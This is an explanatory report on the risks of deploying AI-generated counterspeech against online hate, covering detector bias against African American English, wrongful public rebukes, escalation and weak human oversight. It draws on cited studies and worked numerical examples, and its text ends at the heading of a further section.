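# Risks of deploying automated counterspeech: bias, unequal treatment of dialects, and escalation

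## What automated counterspeech is and whom it can harm

Automated counterspeech is the use of software to write replies to hateful messages and, in some systems, to post them. Older systems selected from prepared replies. Most current ones use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can write a new reply to each post. A platform, a charity or a single activist may run the system. Whether it does more good than harm depends on whether it treats groups of people equally, whether it serves people who write in dialect as well as those who write standard English, and whether it calms hostile exchanges or inflames them.

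### Hate speech and counterspeech

Hate speech is an attack on people because of a group they belong to, or are thought to belong to, such as a race, a religion or a gender. *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*, from The Future of Free Speech, gives the example of a child who tells her mother "I hate you", which isn't hate speech because she is angry at one person and not at a group. Beyond this core meaning, definitions vary. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, note that free-speech law in the United States protects hate speech, while many other countries single out attacks on minorities that incite violence or unrest. Whoever builds a system has to choose a definition, which then applies to everyone who posts.

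Counterspeech is a direct reply to hateful speech, meant to undermine it. This definition, which is close to the one used by the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group in Washington, allows rude replies. Researchers in language technology tend to define counterspeech more narrowly. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 43 studies, gives the most common definition as non-aggressive text that uses credible evidence, factual arguments and alternative viewpoints. The difference matters for software because the replies in real exchanges include insults, and under the broader definition those insults are good examples for a model to copy.

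An exchange involves an author, who wrote the hateful post; a target, the person or group it attacks; and bystanders, who read the exchange. In *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, Benesch, Ruths and colleagues call a reply successful if it changes what the author says or believes, or if it improves the bystanders' norms. They suspect that the effect on bystanders is larger, though it is much harder to observe.

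Susan Benesch and her co-workers also produced the commonly used list of counterspeech strategies, based on a study of spontaneous exchanges on Twitter. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) counts eight strategies, and one reply can combine several. Suppose someone comments under a local newspaper's story about new housing: "Somalis again. Every one of them comes here to sponge off the rest of us. Send them back." Replies might read as follows.

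- Facts: "The council publishes who lives there. Most of them have jobs."
- Hypocrisy or contradiction: "Last week you said they were taking all the work."
- Warning of consequences: "Your name is on this, and your employer can read it."
- Identification with the author or the target: "I'm on the same waiting list as you, but this isn't their doing."
- Denunciation: "That's racist. You are condemning a whole people."
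- Humour: "I'll tell my Somali dentist to stop sponging and finish my filling."
- Tone: "I can hear that you're worried about finding a flat. These are families, though, and they can read this."
- Visual media: a photograph of the neighbours clearing snow together.

The list describes what people do, and some of it would be poor advice. Benesch and her co-authors warn that a hostile tone can escalate the exchange, and they doubt that facts do much to persuade a committed author of hateful speech.

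### Why operators want to automate it

Hateful posts far outnumber the people willing to answer them. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which only 25 per cent of those who had seen hate speech online had stepped in. For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues interviewed ten experienced counterspeakers and surveyed 342 ordinary social media users, nearly all of them American. Of those surveyed, 94 per cent had come across hate speech and 70 per cent had responded at some point, if only with a downvote, but just 8 per cent did so frequently. One of the experienced counterspeakers spent up to two hours at a time looking for posts worth answering.

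The work also wears people down. Most of the ten activists were unpaid, and some became targets themselves. Among the survey respondents, 31 per cent said they had held back for fear of angry, hateful or threatening messages, 22 per cent because they did not know what to say, and 21 per cent for lack of time. Software avoids all three problems. But the most common reason by far, given by 73 per cent, was that they did not think a reply would have any effect, and software does not address that. If they are right, producing replies faster will not help.

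Some people also object to removing hostile posts because deletion silences someone and much hostile content is lawful. Americans who prefer replying to deleting often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". In *Counterspeech*, a literature review, Buerger (2024) observes that neither Brandeis nor the platform executives who have since praised counterspeech cite any basis for the claim that it works. Brandeis also had people in mind, whereas a program that can post thousands of replies may bury a conversation under them, a danger for which Obermaier and colleagues borrow the phrase "censorship by noise". The free-speech case for replies by people therefore applies only partly to replies by machines.

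### One post, five steps

Obermaier and colleagues divide human counterspeech into detection, decision, implementation and aftermath. For automated counterspeech, it helps to split implementation into generating the reply and posting it, because a person can intervene between the two. The comment about the Somali families then goes through five steps: detect, decide, generate, post and follow up.

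The detector is a classifier or language model that marks posts as hateful or harmless, and it marks this comment as hateful. If it had missed the comment, the target would have gone undefended. Misses are more likely when hate is implicit, so the detector might well have missed a comment like "funny how the waiting list works these days". The detector can also raise a false alarm, which harms an author who did nothing wrong. For example, a Somali tenant might write underneath, "Send them back? I grew up across the road." Her comment shares its key words with the attack, so the system may rebuke her instead of defending her. Bonaldi and colleagues report that hate speech and counterspeech can look so alike that classifiers struggle to separate them without the surrounding thread.

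The next decision is whether to answer at all. Facebook has ranked comments partly by likes and replies, so a reply can make the comment it condemns more visible. One respondent in the survey by Mun and colleagues gave this as a reason for not replying. If a comment that three people had seen now reaches three thousand, the added exposure harms the target and bystanders. But an operator who answers only popular posts will tend to leave attacks on small communities unanswered.

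The language model then generates a reply, which may get the facts wrong or accept the premise of the attack. Bonaldi and colleagues reprint a draft in which a model answered a smear against transgender people by describing a rise in hate crimes, but gave a figure for a fall. A human editor had to correct it. In another example, the reply to a call for killing all Jews suggested converting them to a different religion instead. Such replies can misinform bystanders and leave the target reading a defence that accepts part of the attack.

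Posting replies can also cause harm. If the system replies within seconds to every comment this author makes, or if several operators' systems reply to the same comment, the author faces an automated pile-on. Benesch and colleagues treat pile-ons by people as harassment, whatever the motive. Bystanders who suspect that a bot is posing as a neighbour may also distrust the real neighbours in the thread.

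Finally, the author may write back, and the system must either reply again or stop. Obermaier and colleagues warn that a reply can set off further aggression against the victim or whoever intervened, and they cite a large trial on X in which model-written replies risked backfiring. A human counterspeaker takes some of that anger, but a bot can't be harmed by it, so more of it may be directed at the Somali families, who never asked for the reply.

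People targeted by hate speech have had little say in how researchers build automated counterspeech systems. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, reviewed 74 computer-science studies of counterspeech. Nearly half took their hate speech or replies from an existing dataset, and 66 per cent of those used some version of CONAN, a collection begun in 2019 with staff from non-governmental organisations. In 26 studies, the researchers or other academics judged the replies.

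### Three degrees of automation

With automatic posting, nobody reads the reply before it appears. With human approval, a moderator or activist accepts, edits or rejects each reply, and approved replies usually appear under the operator's account. When the software only suggests drafts, a person decides what to say under their own name.

In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, Schmidt and Koch (2026) built and tested a browser tool that drafts counterspeech. The user pastes in a hateful comment, has to add some thoughts, and receives three editable suggestions. Ten participants each answered three hateful posts unaided, then answered the same posts with the tool. The other participants rated the assisted replies higher on average, above all for empathy. But the assisted replies took longer to write, 3.88 minutes against 2.52, although the researchers had expected the tool to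 save time. Some participants also found that its empathetic suggestions left little room for legitimate anger. The sample is tiny, and everyone used the tool second, on posts they had already answered, so the better ratings may partly reflect practice. Practice should have made people faster, though, so it doesn't readily explain the extra time. Because it slows writing, a tool like this offers little to an operator who has to answer a large volume of comments.

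Researchers strongly favour keeping a person involved. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), which proposes a method for generating better replies, warns against using language models autonomously. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) names amplification and backlash as the dangers of deployment. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) warns that a model may respond differently to people according to their language or culture, and recommends human review, audits for bias and a way for users to opt out. These warnings are informed judgements, not measured results. The public seems less worried. In a survey by Mun and colleagues, ordinary users were more open to full automation than activists, who wanted to keep control of what they said. Human approval is also a weak safeguard, because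 people tend to trust a machine's recommendation even when they know it makes mistakes, as Obermaier and colleagues point out. Moderators with hundreds of drafts to review also have a strong incentive to accept them without careful checking.

### Dialect

A dialect is a variety of a language that a community shares. It has its own rules, so its differences from other varieties are not errors. African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many Black Americans speak and many also write online. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that US schools teach and that dominates the text language models learn from.

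Some AAE rules express distinctions that SAE needs extra words to express. "She be working late" uses what linguists call habitual "be" and means that she often works late, whether or not she is at work now. "She working late", with no form of "to be", normally means that she is at work now. A reader who takes both sentences as errors for "she is working late" misses the difference. AAE also allows two negatives to express a single negation, much as Spanish does, so "he don't bother nobody" means that he bothers no one.

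A defender of the Somali families in the thread might write, "They be working two jobs and don't bother nobody." The detector has to classify the comment as harmless, and a model that replies to it has to interpret "be working" as meaning that they regularly work two jobs. Software can fail at either task without any information about the writer's race, because the grammar alone sets the writer apart. Obermaier and her co-authors cite studies in which classifiers marked Black Americans' speech as offensive more often than white Americans'.

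### Counting a detector's mistakes

Three measures describe how often a detector errs. Recall is the share of hateful posts it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts it marks as hateful. Precision is the share of posts marked as hateful that really are hateful. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful.

| | Marked hateful | Passed as harmless | Total |
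|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless posts | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

Recall is 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent, and the false positive rate is 196 out of 9,800, or 2 per cent. But precision is 160 out of 356, about 45 per cent, so a system that replied to every marked post would send more than half its replies to people who had written nothing hateful. This happens even though the detector is not especially bad, because hateful posts are rare and even a 2 per cent error rate on the many harmless posts produces more false positives than correct detections.

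Published figures need the same care. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calculates precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that these mistakes affected fewer than one in every 1,000 posts overall. By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, averaged over the whole world and every kind of violation, not hate speech alone. At that precision, eight or nine of every hundred automated counterspeech replies would rebuke an innocent person. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but deleting a mistaken reply does not undo the public accusation for bystanders who have already read it.

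An average false positive rate also hides who is wrongly flagged. Suppose that writers of AAE produced 1,000 of the 9,800 harmless posts in the table, and that the detector wrongly marked 60 of them. Their false positive rate would be 6 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent (136 of 8,800) for everyone else. An operator who checked only the overall rate would still see 2 per cent.

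## Choosing which posts to answer: how detectors misjudge dialect

Since 2019, several studies have found that detectors mark posts in African American English (AAE) as abusive more often than posts in Standard American English, so a system that relies on such a detector may send AAE writers a disproportionate share of undeserved replies. The clearest measurements are of older classifiers. The evidence on detectors built from language models is more limited, and it doesn't show that the gap has closed.

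### How a detector acquires the bias

To build most detectors, a developer collects posts, pays annotators to label each one as hateful, offensive or harmless, and trains a classifier to reproduce the labels. Hateful posts are rare in a random sample, so developers often search for posts containing words from a list of slurs and insults. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that some of these words are common in everyday AAE, so the search also brings in many ordinary AAE posts. Davidson had helped build one such dataset of 24,783 tweets, of which annotators labelled 19,190 offensive and only 4,163 harmless. A classifier trained on it learns from many AAE posts, often labelled "offensive".

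Annotators usually see only the text. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which to a speaker of African American English (AAE) simply means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company trained on crowdworkers' judgements, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 per cent and the second 6 per cent. Some annotators are unlikely to know the dialect. Of the workers who labelled one large dataset that Davidson and colleagues examined, 48 per cent were in Venezuela.

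Some annotators may know the dialect but dislike it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review of moderation research by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), cites a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A counterspeech system using a detector trained on their labels would rebuke Black writers and leave attacks on them unanswered.

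Detectors can misjudge reclaimed slurs even when annotators mean well. A group reclaims a slur when its members use it among themselves without contempt, as many gay people do with "queer" and many Black Americans do with the form of the n-word that ends in "-a". The text alone may not reveal whether the writer belongs to the group. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for detectors, includes harmless sentences with such words. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four detectors first tested on it, in 2021, judged only about 18 to 40 per cent of these sentences correctly, though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They attribute this to training data that contains plenty of good-natured swearing but few good-natured slurs. They also cite a study in which a toxicity scorer rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens, who trade mock insults partly to cope with real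 ones, as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Detectors can treat even the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. Davidson and colleagues describe earlier research in which Perspective gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man", because "gay" had appeared so often in the abusive part of its training data. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate, and they wrongly flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. This mistake is especially awkward for automated counterspeech, because the people who name a group under attack include its members and defenders.

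Developers then usually settle disagreements among annotators by majority vote. Obermaier and colleagues warn that this can discard the kinds of hate that the attacked minority understands best. Suppose five annotators read "funny how the waiting list works these days" and only the one Somali annotator recognises an attack on Somali families. The comment is labelled "harmless" by four votes to one, and the classifier learns to let such comments pass. A majority would likewise outvote a lone AAE speaker who recognises that a comment is a joke.

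Replacing crowdworkers with committed experts doesn't necessarily help, because people who know a lot about racism may not know the dialect. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, and the resulting classifier still called 2.3 per cent of tweets in Black-associated language sexist, compared with 1.2 per cent of tweets in white-associated language.

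### The first measurements, 2019 to 2022

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on the 24,783 tweets described above and another on a collection of about 100,000, then compared the classifiers' errors by dialect. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that had learned which words are typical of places where many Black or many white people live. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3 per cent of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0 per cent of AAE tweets "abusive", compared with 4.5 per cent of white-aligned ones.

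These rates are only as accurate as the annotators' labels. If annotators wrongly labelled a friendly AAE tweet offensive, a classifier that agreed with them would count as correct, so the real gap may have been wider. Sap and colleagues also ran a test that didn't require inferring dialect, using 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race. The first classifier gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0 per cent of being offensive, against 13.5 per cent for white authors. That gap is smaller, as expected, since many African Americans tweet in AAE only sometimes or not at all.

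The choice of label can change which dialect a detector misjudges more often. For the label "hate speech" rather than "offensive", the first classifier's false positive rate was higher for white-aligned English (3.8 per cent) than for AAE (0.8 per cent). But Davidson and colleagues found that AAE fared worse under the hate label too. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and ran them on random samples of tweets from users who wrote mostly in Black-aligned or mostly in white-aligned language. The classifier trained on Davidson's earlier dataset marked 4.9 per cent of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 1.9 per cent of the white-aligned ones. With the largest dataset, the figures were 11.1 and 6.1 per cent. These were ordinary tweets, which are closer to what an operator's detector would process than the tweets Sap and colleagues used to measure error rates, which had been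 collected by searching for slurs.

Nobody had labelled the ordinary tweets, so some of the difference could reflect real abuse. Davidson and colleagues think this unlikely for racist hate speech, since African Americans are so often its targets. To see how much depended on vocabulary, they compared tweets that shared a word. Among tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word, the classifier trained on Davidson's dataset classified 57.8 per cent of the Black-aligned ones and 64.5 per cent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, reversing the gap. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest dataset classified 7.4 per cent of the Black-aligned ones and 2.7 per cent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Differences in how often people use a few words therefore explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

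Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. They ran two classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, on 50,000 AAE tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again. The share labelled offensive by one classifier fell from 96 to 64 per cent, and the share labelled hate speech by the other fell from 28 to 5 per cent. Grammar seemed to matter much less. Tweets with habitual "be", "ain't", "finna" and other typical forms were labelled offensive about as often as AAE tweets in general (25 to 29 per cent, compared with 28 per cent).

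On this evidence, a detector of that generation would probably have passed "They be working two jobs and don't bother nobody", but might have flagged it if the writer had added a reclaimed word or an emphatic "ass". But Harris and colleagues compared AAE tweets with each other, not with SAE versions of the same sentences, so they could have missed an effect of grammar that all the tweets shared. The reworded tweets were also still classified as offensive more than twice as often as the full sample. Imperfect rewording may explain some of that, since in a hand check of 50 tweets only 78 per cent had lost all their swearing and kept their meaning.

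### Detectors tested since 2024

The gap still appears in software that anyone can download. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The AAE tweets scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity on average, 0.28 against 0.15, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate", the category closest to hate speech. More AAE than SAE tweets exceeded the cut-off for toxicity wherever Ghimire set it, except at the two extremes. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which is surely not quite true, and toxic-bert is an old model whose makers now recommend a successor. The result shows operators what to expect from toxic-bert, which is still in use, but it is little guide to newer classifiers.

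Language models can also act as detectors when asked whether a post is hateful. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 3,000 sentences and on the same sentences rewritten in five dialects. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its verdict on 20.0 per cent of sentences when they were rewritten in African American dialect, compared with 14.4 per cent for the smaller of two Llama 3 models, 10.1 per cent for the larger, and 8.5 per cent for GPT-4-turbo. The larger and newer models changed their verdicts less often. The models were more likely to relabel harmless sentences as "hateful" in African American or Jamaican dialect than in the others, but they also relabelled many hateful sentences as "not hateful".

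These figures do not measure the size of a racial gap. British dialect changed GPT-4-turbo's verdict slightly more often than African American dialect did. A language model wrote all the dialect versions, and some were caricatures that changed the content. It turned "I would put it back in after the procedure" into a string of phonetic spellings and added a remark about having no time "fo' no mess". In a British version, a wish to shoot some children became a wish to give them a good bashing. A detector that changes its verdict on such a sentence may be responding to the changed content. Malik and colleagues also ran the tests in mid-2024, on models that are now far behind newer ones.

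Sabadin and colleagues tested more recent systems, including three "guard models", which are language models trained to judge whether a text is unsafe. They used HateCheck's examples of harmless text that resembles hate speech, such as counterspeech that quotes an insult, and its examples of implicit hate, which contains no slurs or swearing. The English results were as follows.

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
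|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The guard models are much better than a keyword list at catching veiled attacks, but they still flag between a quarter and three-fifths of the harmless look-alikes. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52 per cent of the reclaimed slurs and about 65 per cent of the counterspeech, so an operator who used it could end up sending automated replies to people who were themselves opposing hate. These sentences are deliberately hard, so the rates on ordinary posts would be far lower, and the guard models' makers designed them to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate social media. Sabadin and colleagues declare a commercial interest, as all three are connected with a company that develops a rival kind of detection.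 However, they ran only openly available systems on public sentences and have released their code.

None of these tests compares real AAE and SAE posts, with reliable labels, on a current leading language model. They do show that reclaimed words and quoted insults, both known causes of the old gap, still mislead guard models released in 2025. Studies of related tasks also found errors linked to dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion-recognition models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE, and *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that dialect causes failures in the safety filters of image generators. A strong recent model would probably show a smaller gap than the one Sap and colleagues measured, but an operator would have to measure it to know.

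### From a small gap to wrongful replies

Even a small gap in false positive rates can matter. In an invented example, a detector screens 100,000 posts in SAE and 20,000 in AAE. In each dialect, 2 per cent of the posts are hateful and the detector catches 80 per cent of those. Its false positive rate is 1 per cent for SAE and 2 per cent for AAE, and the system replies to every post the detector flags.

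| | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,000 | 400 |
| Hateful posts that get a reply | 1,600 | 320 |
| Harmless posts | 98,000 | 19,600 |
| Harmless posts that get a reply | 980 | 392 |
| All replies | 2,580 | 712 |
| Share of replies that are wrongful | 38% | 55% |

A difference of one percentage point means that most replies to AAE posts rebuke someone who wrote nothing hateful. AAE posts make up a sixth of all posts but receive 29 per cent of the wrongful replies. The wrongful share of replies to AAE posts would rise to 71 per cent (396 of 556) if only 1 per cent of those posts were hateful.

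A wrongful reply accuses the author in public and can start a quarrel, whereas a wrongful removal usually happens out of sight. Suppose the system tells the Somali tenant who wrote "Send them back? I grew up across the road" that her comment dehumanises immigrants. She may answer angrily, and her friends may join in. The detector may then classify their anger as more hate, causing the system to send more replies. The system would have started the hostility that the operator installed it to calm, and bystanders would have watched it lecture a target of the original attack.

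A reply does have one advantage over a removal, because the post's author can answer it and bystanders can see that she is right. None of the detector studies followed what happened after a mistaken reply, so which effect is stronger is a matter of inference. Mistaken replies do happen in practice, as reviewers found false positives in a live trial in Poland. Obermaier and colleagues expect misclassification to erode trust in all counterspeech over time, which would also harm people who write their own counterspeech.

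### Hate that gets no reply

Detectors also miss hateful posts, which leaves the target to face the attack without a reply. This is most likely when the writer avoids obvious words. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services missed implicit hate, especially hate against LGBTQIA+ people. Their example of implicit hate is a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, which attacks Black people without using a slur or naming them. Detectors may also be more likely to miss abuse written in the standard variety. In the tests by Sap and colleagues, the first classifier labelled as harmless 7.9 per cent of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, compared with 1.1 per cent of such tweets in AAE.

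Moderators and detectors can also miss real hate written in AAE. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBT people face abuse from within the Black community as well as from outside it. If a detector flags many harmless AAE posts, the real attacks are hard to find among them, and a moderator who has learned to distrust alerts about AAE posts may dismiss a correct one. Malik and colleagues found that rewriting a hateful sentence in dialect can also make a language model fail to detect it.

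A low false positive rate may even be a sign that a detector was not built for the way a group writes. Sabadin and colleagues tested their keyword list on Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it online. The list flagged none of the harmless sentences, but it also missed all of the implicit hate, because its Hindi words were all in Devanagari script. An operator who counted only wrongful replies would have concluded that the list treated Hindi speakers best.

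### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, so that the system replies only when the detector gives a higher score. In the invented example, suppose a higher threshold halves both false positive rates, to 0.5 per cent for SAE and 1 per cent for AAE, and lowers recall from 80 to 60 per cent. Wrongful replies fall from 1,372 to 686, but hateful posts without a reply double from 480 to 960. The false positive rate for AAE is still twice the rate for SAE. Ghimire's results suggest that this persistent gap is realistic, since no usable threshold closed it.

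An operator could set a separate, higher threshold for AAE. This would protect Black authors by equalising the false positive rates, but the software would have to guess each writer's dialect. The whole loss of recall would also fall on people attacked in AAE, many of whom are Black themselves, so it is doubtful that the change would make the system fairer.

The error rates that Sap and colleagues reported make it more attractive to reply only to posts marked as hate speech and ignore those marked merely offensive, but detectors have been less accurate on the narrower category. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the 24,783 tweets caught 88 per cent of the offensive tweets but only 53 per cent of the hateful ones, and only 32 per cent of the tweets it marked as hateful carried that label in the data. Newer models should do better, but some serious attacks will still be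 marked merely offensive and get no reply.

Improving the labels addresses the problem closer to its source. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each version of the task. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of judgements, compared with 33.1 per cent for those shown the dialect and 30.1 per cent for those prompted about race. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. When workers said whether the tweets offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference.

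This is good evidence that ignorance of the dialect caused some of the bad labels, and telling annotators the dialect takes little effort. We don't know how many more hateful or abusive tweets they would miss as a result. The sample included tweets that earlier annotators had called hateful or abusive, and the results don't show whether the workers became more accurate or just more lenient. Sap and colleagues suggest that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also didn't test a detector trained on the new labels. Employing annotators who speak AAE would address the ignorance more directly, as long as other annotators didn't outvote them.

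Retraining can in principle reduce both kinds of error, because there is less of a trade-off between them when a detector interprets a dialect more accurately. Harris and colleagues cite work in which correcting the training data reduced bias against AAE more than standard technical fixes did, and another project that added a specialised classifier trained on AAE. They write that developers in 2022 lacked a collection of posts by Black speakers of AAE with reliable labels for hate. Removing swear words before classification would take much less work, but it would also remove evidence when the swearing is part of an attack.

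Switching to a better model offers similar gains, but not to speakers of every language. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one, as the table above shows. In Arabic, though, it missed 63 per cent of implicit hate, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller model, and in romanised Hindi it missed 77 per cent, compared with 72. An operator who upgraded because of the English results would have left Arabic and Hindi speakers with less support than before. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend treating any fix for one community as unfinished until someone has measured its effect on both kinds of error.

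Adding conversational context is the most promising way to improve detection for counterspeech, because the same words can attack or defend depending on what they answer. A capable model that is also given the original comment should classify the Somali tenant's reply as an objection to "Send them back" and not a repetition of it. Context should also help detect veiled attacks, so using it need not reduce recall, though none of these studies measured the gain. However, the software has to process more of people's conversations.

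Giving a detector information about the author is riskier than giving it the thread. Davidson and colleagues note that the n-word means something different when a white user directs it at a Black user, so judging it seems to require knowing both users' race. But when Malik and colleagues introduced a sentence as the words of an African American person, the smaller Llama 3 model's verdict changed in 24.0 per cent of cases, and even GPT-4-turbo's changed in 2.3 per cent. Including the author's race may help a detector allow a reclaimed word, but it may also lead it to flag a harmless sentence. For posts that remain doubtful after the model has processed the thread, Sabadin and colleagues recommend a human reviewer who speaks the language. The same advice makes sense for dialect, because a reviewer who doesn't know AAE is likely to approve the detector's mistakes.

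## Understanding and answering people who write in dialect

Nobody appears to have published a test of counterspeech generation across English dialects, so it is still unknown whether models answer people who write in African American English (AAE) as well as they answer people who write in Standard American English (SAE). Researchers usually assess whether the replies are relevant and well written. Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026) found that small, cheap language models show promise on both counts, which could help charities that can't afford large ones. The relevant evidence on dialect comes from other tasks, such as translation, exam questions, personality ratings and everyday chat.

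This evidence applies unevenly to counterspeech. The findings on comprehension should apply well, because a model that misreads a sentence when translating it will probably also misread it when answering it. The findings on how models judge writers are less certain to apply, because researchers asked the models for ratings, which a counterspeech system doesn't normally give. The studies of replies come closest to the real task, but their models were answering friendly messages about daily life, not rebuking anyone. Most of the models tested are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may describe the cheap models that small operators use better than they describe the leading ones.

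AAE can reach the system in a hateful post, in a harmless post that the detector flagged by mistake, or in someone else's comment in the same thread. In each case, the model has to interpret the writer's meaning correctly to reply sensibly.

### Misreading the post

*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the early tests of how well models understand African American English (AAE). The team collected 346 AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and AAE speakers on the team rewrote each text in Standard American English (SAE). Several models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, then translated texts in both directions, and AAE speakers rated a sample of the results. The models' SAE usually sounded natural but often lost the meaning or tone of the original. The models' tendency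 to remove swearing doesn't fully explain these losses, because they also occurred in texts with no offensive words.

The models correctly interpreted "ain't", double negation and habitual "be", so even in 2023 they would probably have understood "They be working two jobs and don't bother nobody". They had more trouble with expressions that look like Standard American English but mean something else. One model failed to interpret "he faded", which means he is high. When a speaker used the n-word for himself, GPT-4 interpreted it as a reference to somebody else. The models also misread "been", which in African American English can place an event in the distant past.

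Suppose a neighbour defends the Somali families by writing, "They been paid that deposit." In AAE this can mean that they paid the deposit long ago. A model that parses it as "they have been paid that deposit" will treat it as a claim that the families received money, and may answer the neighbour as if she had accused them of living off handouts.

To measure how dialect affects the accuracy of models' answers, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to rewrite 2,850 multiple-choice exam questions and 1,333 logic questions in African American English (AAE), then gave both versions to seven models. GPT-4 Turbo answered 85.3 per cent of the social science questions correctly in Standard American English (SAE) but only 71.1 per cent in AAE. Across the seven models, accuracy fell by an average of about 11 percentage points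 in social science and 10 in the humanities. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate model, yet its social science score fell by more than those of five of the other six, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap. Its score on the logic questions fell by less than two points. Counterspeech is more like social science than logic puzzles, because a good reply depends on facts about people and institutions.

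The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in AAE. On a 100-point readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 40.5 for SAE questions and 48.5 for AAE ones. Simple language suits social media, but if a system simplifies its arguments only for AAE writers, they may reasonably feel talked down to.

The rewriting may account for some of the lost accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues converted the AAE questions back into SAE, 93.7 per cent kept their meaning, so rewriting had probably changed a few of them. But software-generated dialect can also understate the gap. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, cite a study in which models' reasoning scores fell considerably more when AAE speakers rewrote the questions than when software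 inserted AAE features by rule.

De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers and asked models whether each contained any of five grammatical features, such as habitual "be". When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, reasoned before answering, on average it found 98 per cent of the excerpts that contained a feature, and 85 per cent of its detections were correct. Without reasoning it found 91 per cent, but only 57 per cent of its detections were correct. An operator who switches reasoning off to save money may therefore get a model that is worse at recognising dialect. A model may also recognise a construction without understanding it, and the one linguist who supplied the correct answers was not an AAE speaker.

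A good reply also depends on the writer's mood. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) asked six mid-sized models to label 17,479 tweets as positive, negative or neutral, once in the original AAE and once in an SAE translation. Depending on the model, the label changed for 15 to 53 per cent of the tweets. Some of this is general unreliability rather than a response to dialect, because the two least consistent models often changed their label even between two AAE versions of the same tweet. But when Wu and colleagues looked only at tweets that kept their label after translation into SAE and back, 13 to 48 per cent still got a different label in SAE. A counterspeech system with this weakness could mistake a joke for anger and try to calm the writer unnecessarily.

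### Judging the writer

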